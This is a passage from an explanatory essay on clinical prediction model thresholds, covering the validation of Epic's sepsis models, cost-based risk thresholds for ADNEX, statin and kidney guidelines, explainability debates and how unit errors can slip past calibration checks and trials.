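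Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before the first major external validation appeared in 2021. That study and several later ones found that the model ranked patients poorly and was badly calibrated, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

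One suspected reason is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model's score partly reflected a suspicion they already had.

The effect on a threshold is easy to calculate. One of the invented models from an earlier section sends an alert at a 20% risk of death, which a 60-year-old with a MAP of 65 mmHg reaches at a lactate of 3.2 mmol/L. Suppose the developers add 0.8 to the log-odds of every patient whose doctor has ordered antibiotics. The lactate threshold after an order is then:

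(−1.39 + 3 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 1.6 mmol/L

A sepsis model issues no alert for a patient with a lactate of 2.5 mmol/L until the doctor orders antibiotics, and then it issues one immediately. The doctor learns nothing new from this alert, but a validation study counts it as a correct early warning if the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis an hour later.

Researchers can test whether the sepsis model relies on what clinicians already know, even without seeing its formula. They count only the scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture. If the model's accuracy drops sharply, it was relying on that knowledge. According to Wong and colleagues, the first version of the model did not maintain its performance in this test.

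### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can adapt it to their own patients. It is therefore more complex than its predecessor, and it is also proprietary.

Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had adapted the model before using it. For each system, they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

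| Health system | Score needed | Patients flagged who had sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

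A score of 30 would be well above the 60% setting in Michigan and below it at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or send far more alerts than it expected. No guideline could set one threshold for this score, because the same score means different things at different hospitals.

The figures also depend on what a study counts. The table counts each hospital visit once, according to whether the score ever passed the threshold before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues also counted every score separately, according to whether sepsis followed within four hours. By that measure, the sensitivity in Michigan was 25% instead of 60%, and only 2% to 4% of high scores at the four systems were correct. A hospital could learn very little from a sales brochure that gave a sensitivity without saying which method was used.

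In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not influence clinicians. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

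Under Sepsis-3, counting only scores from before the first antibiotic or blood culture order made no difference, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This suggests that some of the model's accuracy still comes from scores recorded after clinicians become concerned. Another measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is, went up, so the lactate restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

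### What remains hidden in the second version

According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic gives its customers full details of the model's development. A hospital that buys the model can therefore check more than an independent researcher can, and missing public documentation is a separate problem from the model's complexity. Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees in February 2025 as the source for Epic's own accuracy figures for the new version, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

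Dutta and colleagues list the types of input: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications, procedures and earlier use of care. "Medications" could include antibiotics, so a reader can't tell from the list alone whether Epic removed the input that had caused concern in the first version.

Unit errors could enter when a hospital installs the model. Staff at Mass General Brigham had to match each model input to the corresponding item in their own records, and then trained the model on about 250,000 visits. If a hospital's creatinine values are all in μmol/L during both training and use, a tree model learns cut points in μmol/L and works normally. But if the units later change, for example because a new laboratory reports in mg/dL, patients with kidney failure would get scores that were too low but believable, as with the reverse unit error in the pneumonia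 model. A list of cut points with their units would help staff catch this before it affected patients.

Updates are easier to check if a hospital keeps the old version running. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues switched their alerts to the new version but kept the old one calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. But the study appeared more than three years after the new version's release. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

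Disclosing the thresholds would have exposed some of the model's problems sooner than others. For the first version, Epic could have published the lactate values that trigger an alert with and without an antibiotic order. A large gap between those values would have revealed the double counting in 2018, before any hospital collected data. The second version would need a separate list of thresholds for each hospital and a new list after each retraining.

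Such a list would not have shown how often the alerts are wrong. At the four health systems, staff would have to review 21 to 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can measure that burden themselves using only the scores and their patients' records.

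## Whether calibrated risks or clinical trials make such thresholds unnecessary

Hospitals may not need thresholds in physical units, since they can count a model's false alarms without knowing any of its thresholds. Many statisticians prefer to state thresholds as risks, because one measurement is rarely enough to decide a case. Some ethicists and researchers in medical AI argue that a model needs no explanation if a good clinical trial has shown that it helps patients.

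### Deriving a risk threshold from the costs of errors

A treatment decision can go wrong in two ways, and one is usually much worse than the other. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how to turn that difference into a risk threshold. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancer. It has nine predictors, including age, ultrasound findings and CA125, a protein in the blood. They give each outcome a cost, roughly the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe harm:

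| | Cancer | Benign tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 15 | 5 |
| Do not intervene | 95 | 0 |

For a woman whose risk of cancer is *r*, the expected costs are:

intervening: 15*r* + 5(1 − *r*)

not intervening: 95*r* + 0(1 − *r*)

At a risk of 3%, intervening costs 5.3 and not intervening costs 2.9. At 30%, the costs are 8.0 and 28.5. The threshold *t* is the risk at which the two are equal:

5(1 − *t*) = (95 − 15)*t*

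*t* = 5 / (5 + 80) = 5.9%, or about 6%

Writing *C* for the cost of a false positive (FP), true negative (TN), false negative (FN) or true positive (TP), the general formula is:

*t* = (*C*_FP − *C*_TN) / (*C*_FP − *C*_TN + *C*_FN − *C*_TP)

This works only if the model is calibrated. If ADNEX's predictions were double the true risk, a woman with a predicted risk of 6% would have a true risk of 3%, and intervening would on average do her more harm than good.

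Researchers often instead choose the threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients, which was 31% for ADNEX. The table compares the two thresholds. The last three columns show Wynants and colleagues' figures applied to 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer.

| Risk threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | Benign tumors treated as cancer | Deaths and severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
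| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 105 |

The 31% threshold leads to 100 fewer errors, but about 25 more women die or suffer severe harm. Minimizing the number of errors means counting a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

Estimates of the relative harms of unnecessary treatment and missed disease are rough, and people disagree about them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts often recommend a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 40% threshold means accepting at most three unnecessary operations for every two cancers.

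Good evidence suggests that the 10% threshold is useful. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a review of validation studies, estimates a 91% chance that ADNEX would be clinically useful in a new center at that threshold, or 95% if the center measures CA125. But the share of cancers the model catches at 10% varies with the patients. It caught 97% in the data used by Wynants and colleagues, but only 32 of 44 (73%) in the non-specialist Danish hospitals studied in *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*. In those hospitals, a 5% threshold would have caught 39 of the 44, but flagged 186 of the 587 women instead of 121.

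Patients' thresholds depend heavily on the decision. *Could Ovarian Cancer Prediction Models Improve the Triage of Symptomatic Women* cites research in which patients said they would want tests for cancer at a risk of 1%. But when Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021) asked 304 adults about cholesterol-lowering statins, the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease had to reach 20% before three-quarters of them wanted the drug. Wynants and colleagues recommend giving patients the risk itself when there is time to discuss it, and using fixed risk groups only in situations such as emergencies.

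### What cutoffs on the inputs cost in accuracy

Wynants and colleagues also object to "dichotomania", the habit of dividing continuous measurements into groups before analyzing them. Doing so discards information, and they recommend applying any cutoff to the model's output instead.

In *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds*, Zihni, Cisek and colleagues (2026) measured the loss from replacing exact values with categories, using data on 3,017 stroke patients from a European registry. Their models predicted whether a patient would be dead or dependent on help after 90 days. For each of three treatment groups, they trained one model on exact values and another on categories taken mostly from stroke guidelines. The glucose categories were below 60, 60 to 140 and above 140 mg/dL, so the second model treats glucose values of 141 and 400 as the same but 139 and 141 as different.

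| Treatment | Patients | AUROC, exact values | AUROC, categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug | 1,981 | 0.807 | 0.785 |
| Clot removal, with or without the drug | 524 | 0.812 | 0.797 |
| Neither | 512 | 0.820 | 0.802 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Zihni and colleagues call the models for the other two groups "statistically equivalent", which is too strong a claim. The AUROC fell by a similar amount in all three groups, and the other two groups were much smaller, so a real loss would have been harder to detect in them.

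In the group that received only the drug, sensitivity fell from 39% to 32%. Among 1,000 such patients, about 267 would have a poor outcome, and the model would identify 86 of them instead of 103. The article's text gives a slightly larger drop than its table. Both sensitivities are low, probably in part because the researchers didn't adjust the risk threshold, which is 50% by default in most software.

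They tried categories because clinicians had suggested them. In their earlier study of 12 stroke clinicians, eight said exact values for blood pressure, cholesterol and glucose added unnecessary detail, and six suggested training a second model with clinical cutoffs. That suggestion is a clearer request for cutoffs in physical units than any in the interviews described earlier, but it came from six people, and they wanted cutoffs on the model's inputs, not a list of the values at which its advice changes.

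The accuracy loss is a good reason to test the effect of guideline cutoffs before building them into a model. It doesn't justify keeping thresholds hidden, because an auditor can calculate conditional thresholds for a model trained on exact values without changing the model.

### Guidelines that use predicted risk

Several current guidelines already base treatment on predicted risk, but they keep measurement cutoffs too:

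| Decision | Risk threshold | Measurement threshold that applies whatever the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a statin (United States, 2026) | 10-year risk of 5% or more | LDL cholesterol of 190 mg/dL or more |
| Starting blood pressure drugs at 130/80 mmHg (United States, 2025) | 10-year risk of 7.5% or more | 140/90 mmHg or more |
| Referral to a kidney specialist (north-east London, 2026) | 5-year risk of kidney failure above 5% | Urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio of 70 mg/mmol or more, unless due to diabetes that is already under treatment |

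The statin figures come from *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, Khan and Eaton's summary of the American cholesterol guideline. Doctors may also consider a statin at a ten-year risk of 3% to 5%. Below 3%, a statin is still reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose LDL is 160–189 mg/dL or whose 30-year risk is at least 10%.

The 30-year criterion greatly expands statin eligibility. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), 41% of untreated American adults without cardiovascular disease now qualify to at least be considered for a statin, up from 26% under the 2018 guideline, an increase of nearly 25 million people. About 16 million adults aged 30 to 59 have a ten-year risk below 3% but a 30-year risk of 10% or more.

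Risk thresholds also depend on the model. The 2026 guideline uses new equations, called PREVENT, whose estimates are about 40–50% lower than those of the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026). A person with an 8% risk under the old equations might have a 4% or 5% risk under the new ones, with no change in health. The committee lowered the thresholds to match. Comparing a model's risk threshold with a guideline's can therefore mislead, because 5% on one equation can correspond to 3% on another.

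For blood pressure, predicted risk mainly affects when treatment starts. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* recommends drugs straight away at 130/80 mmHg for people with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%, or with conditions such as diabetes or kidney disease. Others first try lifestyle changes for three to six months, and start drugs if their pressure is still 130/80 or higher.

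KDIGO's *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), an international guideline, adds three risk thresholds to criteria based on kidney function. It suggests referral to a specialist at a five-year risk of kidney failure of 3–5%, care from a multidisciplinary team at a two-year risk above 10%, and preparation for dialysis or a transplant at a two-year risk above 40%. NHS North East London's *vCKD Referral criteria* (2026) likewise lets a patient qualify for referral through either the risk or a measurement, such as a sustained fall in kidney filtration rate of 15 ml/min/1.73 m² or more per year.

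The equation behind the kidney thresholds doesn't account for patients who die of something else before their kidneys fail, so doctors who use it may refer too many people, as Diabetes on the Net points out.

The measurement cutoffs determine when to use a risk estimate. The guideline recommends PREVENT only for people with an LDL between 70 and 189 mg/dL. If a clinic's software used only the 5% risk threshold, it would not recommend a statin for a 35-year-old with an LDL of 200 mg/dL and a ten-year risk of 1%, although the guideline recommends one at that LDL whatever the risk. An auditor would find this mistake by raising the LDL and checking whether the advice changes at 190 mg/dL.

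### How doctors decide about statins

The best argument for showing doctors a percentage is that they often rely too much on a single measurement. In *Providing clinicians with a patient’s 10-year cardiovascular risk improves their statin prescribing*, primary care doctors read descriptions of invented patients, and some also saw each patient's ten-year risk. Doctors who didn't see the risk prescribed statins most often for the two patients with the highest LDL, who had the lowest overall risk.

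Seeing the risk helped doctors more in some cases than in others. For a 70-year-old man with a fairly low LDL and a risk of 21%, the share of doctors who prescribed a statin rose from 41% to 73%. For the two low-risk patients with high LDL, the share fell by only 9 percentage points, and more than 60% of doctors still prescribed one. *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention* describes a similar pattern in England, where patients often start statins at a risk below the recommended threshold.

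Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, inferred a risk threshold from real prescriptions. Boland and Lehmann had done this for glaucoma with simulated patients. Patel and colleagues used the records of 4,705 patients who had a cholesterol test at Stanford between 2009 and 2013, of whom 22.2% received a statin. They calculated each patient's ten-year risk and fitted this curve:

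P(statin) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₁ × log(risk) + *b*₂))

The statin prescribing curve reaches 50% at a predicted risk of 23.0%, close to the 20% that guidelines treat as high risk. It reaches the average prescribing rate of 22.2% at a risk of 3.6%. Patel and colleagues offer both risks as reference thresholds. These two points imply that about 36% of patients with a 10% risk would get a statin. The wide gap between the thresholds shows that prescribing rose slowly with risk, with no clear turning point, so factors other than predicted risk must have mattered a great deal.

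The thresholds barely changed, to 23.7% and 3.9%, among 23,291 patients seen after American guidelines adopted a risk equation in 2013. Patel and colleagues suggest that few doctors may have used the equation. They also warn that past practice can be wrong or biased, so a hospital shouldn't simply copy a threshold inferred from it.

Risk alone can also leave out years of life lost and patients' preferences. A fatal heart attack at 50 takes away many more years than one at 79, but both count as one event in a ten-year risk. The cardiologist Venk Murthy made this point in a comment reported by MDedge, and added that patients differ in how much treatment they want.

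### The argument that a good trial is enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has never required an explanation for everything that works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. Evidence of benefit justifies these treatments. By the same reasoning, hospitals should judge an opaque model by carefully testing how well it performs.

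Good explanations can also be wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. A large randomized trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. A model whose thresholds all look sensible could likewise lead to worse outcomes for patients.

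A trial also tests the alert, the nurses' response and the treatment together. Its results will be worse if the alert comes too late, nurses ignore it, or the treatment it prompts doesn't help, and a list of thresholds can't show any of these problems.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanation methods such as heat maps can't establish whether a particular prediction is right, and may give clinicians false confidence. They recommended thorough validation instead. *To explain or not to explain* adds that clinicians may mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez wrote in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026) that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

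Because such explanations are weak, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued instead for building models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. Rudin also argued that readable models are often about as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as laboratory results. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, explanations added after a model is built still dominate in clinical AI.

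Newer results, such as the one-enzyme regression for hungry bone syndrome and the plain MAP alarm, mostly support Rudin on accuracy. Epic's second sepsis model is an exception, because its decision trees outperformed the logistic regression they replaced. But that first version had other faults, so the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully built readable model would have done.

Ghassemi and colleagues' objections apply less to conditional thresholds than to heat maps. A heat map approximates what influenced a prediction, while a conditional threshold is a test result that anyone with access to the model can reproduce. The threshold doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does or show whether the alert helps.

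### Errors that calibration and trials can miss

A model can look well calibrated in spite of a unit error. Suppose a kidney model expects the albumin-to-creatinine ratio in mg/g, but one clinic sends it in mg/mmol. The clinic's numbers are about nine times too small. (KDIGO rounds the factor to ten and gives its cutoff as 30 mg/g or 3 mg/mmol.) The model predicts a five-year risk of kidney failure of 3% for 3,300 patients. For 3,000 of them this is correct, but the other 300 come from the clinic and have a true risk of 9%:

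| Patients | Predicted risk | Kidney failures | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 with the right unit | 3% | 90 | 3.0% |
| 300 with the wrong unit | 3% | 27 | 9.0% |
| All 3,300 | 3% | 117 | 3.5% |

The model recommends referral for none of the clinic's 300 patients, although all of them have risks above the 5% referral threshold. An overall observed risk of 3.5% against a prediction of 3% would not alert anyone to the problem. A range check probably wouldn't help either, because a ratio of 40 is plausible in either unit. Checking calibration separately at each clinic would reveal the error, but only after five years of follow-up. If the documentation included a line such as "for this patient, the advice changes at 250 mg/g", the clinic's staff could notice the wrong unit on the first day.

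Calibration also depends on the care patients currently get. This isn't a problem for ADNEX, because a tumor is cancerous or benign before anyone operates. But when the outcome is death, a calibrated model can predict a low risk for patients whom treatment is keeping alive, as it did for patients with very high sodium. The cost formula needs the risk without treatment, which a model trained on treated patients doesn't estimate.

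A randomized trial is better protected against this, because it would count the deaths if the model's output led doctors to withdraw treatment. But its main result is an average across all patients. In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 patients in each group, 800 die with usual care and 700 with the model, which is a clear success. In each group, 300 patients come from a clinic with a unit error, where 24 die with usual care and 36 with the model. A researcher who analyzed this clinic separately couldn't rule out chance, since the difference is not statistically significant. The trial would justify using the model, and the error would continue to harm patients at the clinic.

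Trials also provide evidence only about the options they compare. The trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index compared it with usual care, so they couldn't show whether a MAP alarm at 73 mmHg would have worked as well.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because a model's output, unlike the dose in a tablet, depends on each hospital's data, units and software updates. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different score thresholds at different hospitals, so a trial at one of them would be weak evidence for the others. Hospitals also can't run a new trial after every update, but they can recalculate a set of conditional thresholds in an afternoon and compare it with the previous set.

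Doctors who don't know how lithium works still know the dose in milligrams and the blood level at which it becomes toxic. Knowing where a model's advice changes is closer to knowing a dose than to knowing a mechanism. So although London's argument shows that a hospital can do without knowing the mechanism, it is much less convincing as a reason to do without knowing where the model's advice changes.

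### Translating a risk threshold into measurements

Stating a threshold as a risk doesn't prevent anyone from stating it in physical units as well. For the invented model's 60-year-old with a MAP of 65 mmHg, the lactate thresholds calculated earlier correspond to these numbers of false alarms:

| False alarms accepted per correct alert | Risk threshold | Lactate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 20% | 3.2 mmol/L |
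| Up to 9 | 10% | 1.6 mmol/L |

The first two columns reflect Wynants and colleagues' argument about weighing false alarms against missed cases, and the third shows its consequence for one patient. A committee could reasonably debate whether to accept four false alarms or nine. The lactate column shows that accepting nine would mean alerts at lactate levels below the 2 mmol/L in the definition of septic shock, which the members might not have expected from the percentages.

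The translation has to start from the risk. If the committee started with a lactate of 2 mmol/L for everyone, the risk it accepted would vary with each patient's age and blood pressure. The statisticians warn against this mistake, and the doctors in the statin experiment made a similar one when they prescribed statins to low-risk patients because their LDL was high.

Some models' thresholds are hard to express in physical units. A user of the Hypotension Prediction Index can't enter a MAP, and a model that takes X-rays as input has no laboratory value to vary. For such models, hospitals have to rely more on trials, calibration and comparisons with simple alternatives.
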